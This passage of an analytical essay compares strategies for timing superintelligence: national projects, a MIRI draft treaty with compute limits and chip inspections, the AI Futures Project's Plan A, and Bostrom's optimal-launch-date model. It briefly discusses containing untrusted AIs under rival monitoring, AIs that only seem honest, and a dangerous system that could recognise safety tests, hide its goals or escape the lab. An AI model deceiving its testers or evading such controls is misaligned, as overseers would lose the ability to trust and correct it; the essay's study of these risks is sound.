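| The project delays and adds strong checks, but loses its lead | 20% | 8% | 26% |
| The project delays without adding checks, and power becomes more concentrated | 8% | 20% | 26% |

In the second row, the national project only replaces a foreign danger with a domestic one. Aschenbrenner would dispute the 5% in the first row, because he thought a chief executive was more likely than the state to abuse superintelligence. If *b* were 15% for the separate companies too, the merger would cut the total from about 28% to 19%. The value of a national project therefore depends heavily on whether people trust a government or a company more, which could change at the next election.

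Delay raises the chance of a power-dominated launch when the leader pauses alone for longer than its lead, when a rival can steal the model during the wait, or when the leader gains time by putting all the computing power under one small group without limiting that group's power before the superintelligence is ready. Delay lowers the chance when rivals slow down as well, or when the leader is far enough ahead to spend a few months on security, audits and divided control. Threatening sabotage can help hold rivals back, but it works better against a large, visible project than against a small, hidden one.

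With leads of only a few months, a long halt by the United States alone would probably make a power-dominated launch more likely. A short delay to secure the models and put them under the control of more than one person would probably make it less likely, even if it used up most of the lead. These checks have to be in place before the launch, because afterwards the people they are meant to restrain may be able to refuse them.

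## An international halt or slowdown by treaty

If the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a treaty that would apply everywhere and could last for decades.

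The AI Futures Project set out its slower alternative, Plan A, in July 2026. Under this plan, the United States and China would let AI keep improving, but at a pace they controlled together. The project's *AI 2040* presents this as a way to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Their treaty would implement the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares call for in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. Nobody understands a modern neural network well enough to predict how it would act in a situation unlike its training.

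Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power for much smaller risks.

The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
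| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ to modify a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

According to the figures in *AI 2027*, a developer could have trained GPT-3 under these rules with the inspectors' permission, but GPT-4 would have exceeded the ban's compute threshold about twentyfold. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. People could go on using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

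To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to move its AI chips into facilities that inspectors can visit. Owners could keep small clusters elsewhere, up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running constantly at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the inspection threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and breaking them deliberately with so few chips would take a long time.

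Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in just over four years, and a developer could achieve it without permission. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and inspectors would allow medium-sized training runs to use only techniques on an approved list.

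The research ban would be harder to verify than the limits on chips, which inspectors can count, because a researcher can work out even a major idea on paper. Scher and colleagues still think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. But one idea can matter a great deal. By the estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

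Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

The treaty is also harder to apply now than when it was written. The halt was meant to begin before anyone had trained an AI that could do much of AI research itself, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. OpenAI's "research intern" suggests that this point is close. A treaty signed today might therefore need inspectors to watch what customers do with AI, which is far more intrusive than checking the size of a training run.

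### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story in which the American government makes good decisions and every other government behaves as it probably would. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

1. In the late 2020s, after a series of alarming advances, an American president proposes joint regulation and China agrees.
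2. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
3. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Millions or billions of these AIs work on making more advanced AI safe.
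5. Around 2040, if the researchers have succeeded, governments give AI some of their powers and allow it to build superintelligence.

Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Axios that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Customers' conversations would also stay private. These disclosures would let outsiders look for dangerous practices or hidden loyalties, and would let companies in other countries catch up, so no single developer would have an overwhelming lead.

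The plan depends on getting useful safety research from AIs that people don't fully trust. Companies would keep these AIs in data centres with connections too slow to copy a model out, and AIs from rival companies would monitor everything the AIs did. Alexander thinks these measures could contain a human-level system but not a superintelligence. Researchers would use the time to train AIs that were honest as far as anyone could tell, and those AIs would then look for designs that people could prove were safe.

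In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that human researchers alone would probably not solve the problem in a decade. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, might solve it in a few years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the plan to fail before that. As Kokotajlo describes its view, people would approve AIs that only seemed honest, and everything those AIs later discovered about safety would be suspect. Scher and colleagues accept that automated safety research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

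Which proposal is better depends largely on which side of this disagreement is right. If people cannot recognise an honest human-level AI, Plan A's extra decade gains very little and leaves the world full of untrustworthy systems. If they can, a halt lasting decades would mean doing without honest human-level AIs, which are likely to be the most productive safety researchers anyone will have.

Plan A puts the chance that governments will adopt something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do, and he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI in the present race. If total catastrophe and loss of control describe roughly the same disaster, following Plan A would lower the risk by at least 35 percentage points, and raising its chance of adoption from 5% to 20% would lower the overall risk by about 5 points. These are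 one forecaster's judgements, and there is no record of similar events to check them against.

### Who ends the halt and who launches

Both proposals would give the United States and China control over how long people wait, but they lead to different launchers.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Expected length | Potentially decades | To about 2040, or longer if safety research fails |
| Progress during the wait | Almost none in general-purpose AI | Up to human-expert level |
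| Who can relax the limits | The United States and China, by consensus | The United States and China, together |
| Likely launcher | A project under global monitoring | Several companies in several countries |

The treaty's Executive Council would at first have only these two members. A technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Since the council would act by consensus, either country could prevent the halt from ending.

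Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt when safety researchers have solved alignment problems for years, experts agree that the methods will work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. They also suggest a globally monitored project to continue development, which would probably be the launcher. A faction in one government would find it hard to take over while the other government's inspectors were present. But the two governments could still agree to use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, and the draft treaty would give other countries no vote on the council unless they became members.

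Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people with enhanced intelligence might solve the technical problem during a halt. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, includes intelligence enhancement as a possible condition for ending an indefinite halt. Vinge also favoured amplifying human intelligence, but as a gentler route to the singularity, whereas under a halt the enhanced people would be scientists who tell everyone else when it is safe to proceed.

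If enhancement worked only on embryos, the halt would have to last at least about twenty years, while the children grew up and learned the subject. The public would also have to trust a small group whose reasoning few people could check. Raising their intelligence wouldn't guarantee that they were wiser, and a government that controlled the enhancement programme would strongly influence whom they worked for.

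Plan A's launch has two stages. First, once researchers are confident the AIs are safe, governments would let them make certain final decisions, such as whether to fire nuclear weapons. Elected politicians and China's leader would still decide ordinary policy. In the second stage, the AIs would start building superintelligence, but only when they knew how to do it safely, which Alexander says could take until 2100. Each country, or each company or user, would probably choose its own AIs' values, and the AIs would bargain over any conflicts.

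An AI system that refuses to help with a coup protects whoever already governs. In a democracy, this might prevent the seizures of power that Davidson and colleagues describe, but in a dictatorship it might protect the dictator from officers or citizens who would otherwise remove him. Plan A makes it less likely that one government will rule the world, but it could make each existing government much harder to overthrow.

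A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement doubts that private companies would still be in charge by then. The reader argues that if politicians believed superintelligence was close enough to justify a deal with China, they would probably nationalise the companies. Plan A would then become a deal between two national projects, and power within each country would be much more concentrated than intended.

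### Secret projects

Frontier AI should be harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme was, because it needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly in data centres too big to hide, and trace many of the rest through manufacturers' sales records. Inspectors at chip factories would track new chips. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop, but Kokotajlo expects it to add at most about 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

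The project calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In its model, cutting research computing power to a tenth slows an intelligence explosion so that one year of progress takes about six years, with an 80% range of three and a half to eight. The project's members disagreed about secret projects while writing the plan, and they describe their uncertainty as substantial.

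Scher and colleagues argue that the number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total. If a country hid 100,000 H100s and ran them at half their full speed, it could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about five days. That would flagrantly violate the treaty even if the hidden chips were a tiny fraction of the world's stock. A GPT-4-sized model is harmless enough today, but after ten years of secret improvements in algorithms, the same amount of computation might produce a far more dangerous model.

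A secret project would also gain more from cheating under the treaty than under Plan A. Under the treaty, everyone else's AI would stop improving, so even slow progress would eventually put the secret project ahead. Under Plan A, the legal projects would improve too, and by the mid-2030s the secret project would face rivals with AI at the level of human experts. Its best opportunity would come during the pause that follows, when the legal projects stop improving.

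Cheats could also use the research published under Plan A in secret. A reader's comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* adds that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The draft treaty addresses this by banning large modifications of old models and research into such techniques, while Plan A relies mainly on controlling large clusters of chips. If a breakthrough made small clusters sufficient, neither the treaty's inspections nor Plan A's would work well.

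### A halt that lasts too long or ends too soon

A halt that ends only when two governments agree could continue long after it stopped being useful. Experts might never reach the consensus that Scher and colleagues want, and a government comfortable with the existing balance of power would have little reason to risk changing it. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, so leaders should be ready for a long wait and can end it early if the problem turns out to be easy. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

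How much harm a decades-long halt would do depends heavily on one's moral view. At the present rate of 62 million deaths a year, about 1.9 billion people would die in thirty years, close to a quarter of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a thirty-year halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 23 percentage points to save more existing people than it let die. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk of extinction enough to justify a halt, but by this measure, even eliminating that risk would justify only about 13 years of delay.

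The same reduction could justify a far longer halt on an impersonal view, and Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger could justify one on either view. The 1.9 billion is also an upper estimate, since the treaty would allow narrow AI for medicine and a new superintelligence could not save everyone at once. Plan A would lose fewer lives because its human-level AIs could do medical research while people waited, and Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035.

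Alexander worries more that a deal would collapse. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in 2026. The risk of collapse is his main reason for wanting to finish within a decade or two. He also fears that dangerous AI will eventually need so little hardware that nobody can inspect for it, and that nuclear war, pandemics and failing politics will become more threatening the longer people wait.

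If Plan A collapsed, the race would restart with far more chips than before. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, calls this build-up "dry tinder". Kokotajlo says there could be ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If the project's estimate works in both directions, ten times the computing power could shorten an intelligence explosion from a year to two months. This overhang argument is much stronger than the one about the six-month pause, because chips would accumulate for years while governments restricted their use.

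The plan would let each side destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down. Rivals could hold remote switches that disable the chips. They could also build the data centres in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that an attack would be less likely to start a war.

That might work in the early years. By 2037, however, only 8% of Americans in the scenario do paid work, and AI does most other work. Destroying the data centres would then shut down much of the economy, and a government might hesitate to provoke such a shutdown even if it caught the other side cheating. The threat would discourage both sides from leaving the deal, but it could also lead them to overlook small violations.

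Limiting the number of chips would leave less to destroy. The AI Futures Project suggests a variant of Plan A that would do this, and thinks it would also be easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues considered going further and having governments dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that then broke the treaty might need ten years or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they wanted people to keep the benefits of today's AI and thought a milder treaty would be easier to negotiate.

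### Policing the halt

Some critics think concentrating political power to control AI is more dangerous than AI itself. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion of Plan A, one commenter compares it to burning down a house to unblock the kitchen sink. Another asks who would set the ceiling on AI's capabilities, and what would stop them from keeping AI scarce so that favoured companies could charge more for it. In an economy that ran on AI, control of the ceiling would be so valuable that powerful groups would compete for it.

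In the same discussion, one participant imagines American immigration officers carrying out the raids, with a larger budget and orders to search for illegal data centres. He doubts that they would try hard to avoid accusing innocent people. Another replies that officers could shut down a data centre and tell its staff to find other jobs, without imprisoning or deporting anyone. That reply works for a large data centre, but less well for the treaty's research ban, which would require governments to question scientists about their ideas.

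Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares chip controls with the rules for controlled medicines. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies must record each sale. Even so, a month's supply of the sedative Xanax costs only $14. The comparison shows that a government can track a dangerous product without watching everyone. It is weaker evidence about a treaty in which two governments can veto a technology worth trillions of dollars, because few people could gain lasting power by controlling the supply of Xanax.

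Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse their treaty. They mainly reply that the present race is worse, because it may leave one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence. They suggest limiting what inspectors may do, publishing more about their work and requiring several countries to share control.

A long halt needs much better protection against abuse than a short one, because the risk of abuse accumulates each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year of enforcement carries a 0.5% chance that someone captures the system and rules through it, and that the launch at the end carries a further 5% chance of a takeover by power-seeking people. A ten-year halt then has about a 10% chance of ending in a power-dominated outcome, and a thirty-year halt about an 18% chance. If the race carries a 19% chance, as in one of the previous section's examples, the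 shorter halt cuts the danger roughly in half, but the longer one hardly reduces it.

This reply is much less persuasive to someone who doesn't expect superintelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology. In a passage quoted by a commenter, they argue that containing a superintelligence means uniting behind central control of AI, whereas protecting people from terrorists, monopolies or undemocratic governments that use ordinary AI means spreading power and making AI widely available. Plan A tries to do both by having several companies share their research under common limits, though two governments would still set those limits.

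Another sceptic in the discussion would support some international restrictions if AI raised annual economic growth above 10%, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or caused a security threat far worse than anything so far. Waiting for these signs would avoid imposing heavy controls for nothing. But AI could automate its own development before it changed the wider economy, and the growth figures might then arrive too late. Scher and colleagues want to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear.

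### What the United States and China would give up

Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal after the United States had clearly won. Both treaty proposals would make the offer while the race was still close, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead under theirs. Alexander thinks China would accept because it is behind and would prefer a tie to defeat. China also shares many American worries about social disruption and losing control of AI.

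American leaders have less obvious reasons to accept a tie. Kokotajlo compares the deal with nuclear arms control, in which a leading power restrained itself to get an agreement, but he sees two differences. An American superintelligence might kill Americans, whereas nuclear weapons rarely threaten the country that owns them. A president might also be able to use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, which can't easily be done with nuclear weapons. If he is right, the deal would protect the United States from its own project as well as from China's.

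Each proposal has a serious drawback for someone who most fears a Chinese launch. The treaty, if it worked, would stop China from launching first, but would also give Beijing a veto over any later launch. Plan A would give Chinese companies human-level AI at about the same time as American ones. The Chinese government could not easily conquer anyone with it, because others would have equally good systems, but it could still use AI to replace soldiers and police who might refuse orders. China's own population could then face the permanent dictatorship that Aschenbrenner fears.

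Inspections would also expose secrets. Under the treaty, staff of the technical body would see the code and data for any training run above the lower threshold, though they could not take copies away. Plan A would make most of this information public, so companies would lose part of their competitive advantage, but spies would have less to steal besides the finished models.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. The United States could act before a treaty existed, but this approach would work only while China remained behind.

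### Public support and official talks

The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement is the clearest public request for such a ban. It makes strong public support one of the conditions for lifting the prohibition, but gives no method for measuring it. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council could relax the limits without asking the public.

The number of signatures shows that many people care about the issue, but it doesn't measure what share of the public agrees, because people who oppose a ban had no reason to sign. Kokotajlo believes large parts of the public already dislike AI and would support shutting down its development. That may be true, but disliking AI is different from accepting foreign inspectors, restrictions on research and a possible confrontation with countries that refuse to join.

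No government has adopted either proposal. In the version of the treaty published in conference proceedings in July, Scher and colleagues (2026) still acknowledge that the political will is missing. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as exchanging information and building confidence, and adding restrictions as trust grows.

Unofficial talks have already done some of this work. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University says it has held 14 rounds of discussions on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. The two have also published three reports on terminology. Agreeing on terms matters because a treaty's limits would depend on what counts as training or as an AI chip. But these are "Track 2" talks, meaning the participants are experts who cannot commit their governments.

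## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of the best launch date

Scher and colleagues would leave governments and scientists to decide when a halt should end, whereas Bostrom tried to calculate how long people should wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs the lives that safety research could save against the lives lost while the research goes on. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and most of the delays he arrives at are short. In "Astronomical Waste" he had counted future generations and could justify millions of years of delay.

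Bostrom had already argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a person-affecting view favours speed, according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, and the paper adds numbers to that argument.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without it, the average person alive today has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would still die in accidents, but on average they would live for another 1,400 years or so. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

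(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections too. But the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on a cure for ageing. It would be 33% if a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The model also assumes that everyone receives the treatment, which depends on who launches. Suppose a small group launches and extends the lives of only 1% of people, leaving everyone else with 40 years. The average after a successful launch is then about 54 years, and the threshold drops to 25%. Even 25% is too high, because 99% of people would be accepting that chance of death for no gain.

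### How long to wait

People can also wait while research makes the launch safer. If they want to maximise their life expectancy, the best delay in years is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today and *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), so an annual fall of 10% gives an *r* of about 0.105. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

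If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243, or about 2.68. Its natural logarithm is 0.99, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of about 9.4 years. At the model's death rate, about a fifth of the people alive today would die during the wait. But the risk at launch would fall to 19%, and average life expectancy would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

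Rearranging the formula gives a rule that is easier to follow, which is to launch as soon as the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The table applies this rule to several rates of progress.

| Annual fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
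| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

From a starting risk of 50%, the wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when research lowers the risk at a middling rate of roughly 8% a year. At that rate, the work takes a long time but lowers the risk enough to justify the deaths during the wait. If research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, a year's work removes half a percentage point while 2.5% of people die, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, it has done nearly all it can in under two years.

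When the starting risk is very high, even slow research is worth waiting for, because an early launch would probably save nobody. But if research did not reduce the risk, the best choice in the model would be to launch immediately even at a 95% risk, since a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 70 years on average.

The constant death rate makes the model's launch date too early. A rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the actual number. Many of those deaths will come decades from now, when today's young people are old. With the present death rate of about 0.75%, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The best figure for today's population is between the two, because its death rate will rise as it ages.

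### Discounting, better lives and fear of risk

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom models this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. At that rate, the 1,400 years of life after a successful launch are worth about 33 of today's years, and the 40 years without a launch are worth about 18. Discounting therefore reduces the value of a successful launch from 35 times that of an ordinary life to less than twice, which makes people less willing to risk a launch.

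Adding the 3% discount rate to the 50% example lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3 when the risk falls by 10% a year. When the risk falls by 1% a year, the best policy changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Bostrom writes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high, but 3% is enough to produce one in the 1% case.

He also expects life after superintelligence to be better. If it is twice as good, the two waits drop to 6.7 years and zero. Discounting then has the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner. But a better life can justify only so much hurry, because people would want to reach even an infinitely good future alive. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, they should never launch while the risk is above 34%.

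If safety progress is slow, the best launch date can move by decades, depending on whether life after superintelligence is as good as life now or twice as good. Nobody can measure beforehand how good that life will be, and it depends partly on who is in charge.

Most people are also reluctant to gamble with their lives. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between dying immediately and doubling their remaining lifespan. He gives each extra year somewhat less value than the one before, using the function

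*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

where *x* is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life and *γ* measures aversion to risk. He takes a *γ* of 0.26 from studies in health economics. In the example with better lives and risk falling by 10% a year, this lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to a little over eight.

A *γ* of 0.26 implies little caution. Someone with that value would refuse the coin flip for a doubled lifespan but accept it for one about 2.6 times as long. A person with 40 years left would take a 50% chance of dying today for a 50% chance of 104 more years. The studies asked about ordinary medical choices, so they probably don't show how people feel about a gamble of this size. The economist Charles Jones found in a growth model that the acceptable risk from AI is very sensitive to this kind of assumption.

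### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time until a system is ready and a deliberate pause before it is used on a large scale. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterwards, they can test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year. After that, he expects progress to return to its earlier pace for several years and eventually become very slow.

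In his scenarios the risk falls by 70% a year during the burst, 25% during the following year, then 5% or 10% a year, and finally 2%. Suppose the burst lasts four months and the risk starts at 20%. The burst reduces it to about 13%, and the next year reduces it to 10%. If progress then slows to 5% a year, the simple rule without discounting is to launch at any risk below 32%, so the best pause is 16 months. If the risk starts at 50%, the rule gives the same 16 months, and people launch with a 25% chance of killing everyone.

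Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause achieves most when the system is finished but not yet in general use. In some of his scenarios, even speeding up development is worthwhile, because the productive months of testing then start sooner.

This works only if the launcher can stop. A developer that hurries to finish a system and then finds a rival two weeks behind has given up years of ordinary safety research and can't use the burst of progress that was supposed to replace it. In the 20% example, a three-month lead is long enough to cut the risk to about 15%, roughly half the reduction the full 16 months would achieve. If Bostrom is right that progress is fastest at the beginning, even the short leads of 2026 are worth protecting.

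Bostrom's reason for expecting the burst is plausible, but he has no data on how large it would be. The same system could also be the most dangerous one to study, particularly if it can hide its goals or escape from the laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect researchers to find problems in those months that they couldn't fix.

Research can also reveal how dangerous a system is, and Bostrom models this with safety tests. At the start of the pause, the developer doesn't know whether the risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and considers each equally likely. It runs a test every time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 40% risk fails a test 40% of the time.

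The average risk is 50% at the start and 40% by the time of the first test. By Bayes' rule, passing that test lowers the developer's estimate to about 24%, and failing it raises the estimate to about 64%. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. This policy does better than any launch date fixed in advance, although tests like these can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

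Bostrom notes that the tests help only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A company whose system fails a test may feel unable to wait if a rival is about to launch. Bostrom's model also relies on the assumption that a system's chance of failing rises in proportion to its danger, but a dangerous system that recognised the test could pass every time.

The best date also depends on the death rate during the pause. If war or engineered disease doubled that rate, the best pause would be somewhat shorter. A medical breakthrough would lengthen it. Bostrom imagines that people become confident of a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence, with less risk of dying first than they would face in ten years today. *Superintelligence 27* argues that even a modest chance of very long lives without superintelligence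 should make people who hold a person-affecting view much more afraid of extinction.

Several readers complained that the paper never estimates that chance. They suggested medical research on ageing, or preserving people's brains after death in the hope that future technology could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait. He thought that brain preservation faced major social obstacles, since almost nobody signs up for it, and that research on ageing had been slow. Both points are fair, but a paper whose argument depends on 170,000 deaths a day should cover other ways of preventing them in more depth.

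### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old would very likely survive a ten-year delay, but many people in their eighties would not. Someone who is poor or in pain has less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom therefore argues that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, should want an earlier launch.

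Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. He also considers how people's concern for one another affects the best launch date. Grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might want an earlier one to save their grandparents, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

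One view that would justify much longer waits is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from later years. On this view, the main danger is that a failed launch will kill people who are still young. Bostrom thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it now. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If people value life that much when they are old and ill, they would probably value it even more if they were young again.

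The argument from priority for the worst off works only if they receive the benefits. A launcher who wanted dominance might give rejuvenation to its supporters and use the same technology to control everyone else. The poor and the sick would then benefit least, despite having taken the most risk.

### How pauses misfire

All these models assume that people can choose the launch date. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has this control, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some would change who launches, for example by moving work underground or into the military. Most of the others would reduce the safety that a pause provides or make the wait more harmful.

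A pause could come too early, for instance, and if nothing bad happens, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Unsuccessful warnings can have the same effect, because the people who gave them lose credibility. Badly written rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork without reducing the danger. A pause might also cause a recession, and people who expect to become poorer may fight harder over what is left.

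The campaign could backfire. If campaigners call AI too dangerous to build, governments might see how powerful it is and compete harder for it. Some campaigners might turn to violence, and companies might respond to political pressure by pushing safety researchers aside. But Bostrom says even a failed campaign might lead governments or donors to fund more safety research as a less drastic alternative.

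One reader dismissed most of the list as straw men, and argued that a pause in 2023 might have been too early but one in 2026 probably wouldn't be. The timing point is reasonable, given how much AI research the companies have already automated. The rest of the list is harder to judge because Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these failures is. Several would also happen without a pause, because governments already know AI is strategically important and companies in a race already have a reason to ignore their safety researchers.

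### Three kinds of pause

Which of these failures occurs depends largely on who stops and who makes them stop. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading company uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it can't easily become permanent because it expires when a competitor catches up. If the danger is obvious by then, the competitor may agree to stop as well.

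The same company still launches if its pause is shorter than its lead over rivals and nobody steals the model. It also keeps sole control of the launch, so the pause protects the public from a worse rival but not from the company's own leaders.

A government moratorium can last longer, but it risks more of the failures on Bostrom's list, including self-coups, in which sitting leaders use their office to seize more power. The launcher could become the state if the moratorium exempts the military, or a foreign competitor if it stops only domestic companies.

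Bostrom thinks officials who impose a moratorium to solve a practical problem are more likely to let development resume than politicians who came to power in a movement against AI. A government could instead allow a launch once a system met certain safety standards. He considers this better in theory, but doubts that anyone could write precise enough standards.

An international ban with good inspections removes many of the rivals. Bostrom sees its main drawback as the risk that it might never end, because development could not continue anywhere. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps deciding to get into the cold water in a minute. Even if no individual behaves this way, the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with good reasons to wait a few more decades. By the time those decades have passed, others with the same reasons have replaced them.

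A ban with weak inspections favours launchers who cheat or refuse to join, while strong inspections might give the international body in charge the power to decide who launches if the ban ever ends. The short agreed pause that Bostrom suggests for two closely matched projects would need less inspection and oversight.

The paper mostly sets aside the question of who launches, but its formula can account for part of it. If each year of waiting carries a 2.5% chance that a power-seeking group launches first, and this is as bad as death for everyone else, the effect is the same as doubling the death rate before launch. In the example with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait drops from 9.4 years to 4.3. An agreement that removed the danger of a power-seeking group launching first would restore the longer wait.

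Treating such a launch as no worse than death may be too optimistic. Some readers feared that a superintelligence obedient to a few powerful people would keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another reader replied that owners of superior machines would have no economic use for servants, but this doesn't account for owners who enjoy dominating others. The paper's models can't represent a life worse than death, because they require the quality of life after a successful launch to be positive.

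### Future generations, consent and the 97% figure

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom has been a major influence on him, but the paper dismayed him. His main complaint is that it leaves out people not yet born. Bostrom says openly that he set future generations aside, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion after publishing the argument for it.

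In an online reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, and that it isn't the view he would endorse overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that philosophers make progress by examining one part at a time. He accepted that people would probably quote the paper without its qualifications. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. A critic answered that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change over many decades, and that hardly any politician would be indifferent to human extinction, even if everyone alive today died happy.

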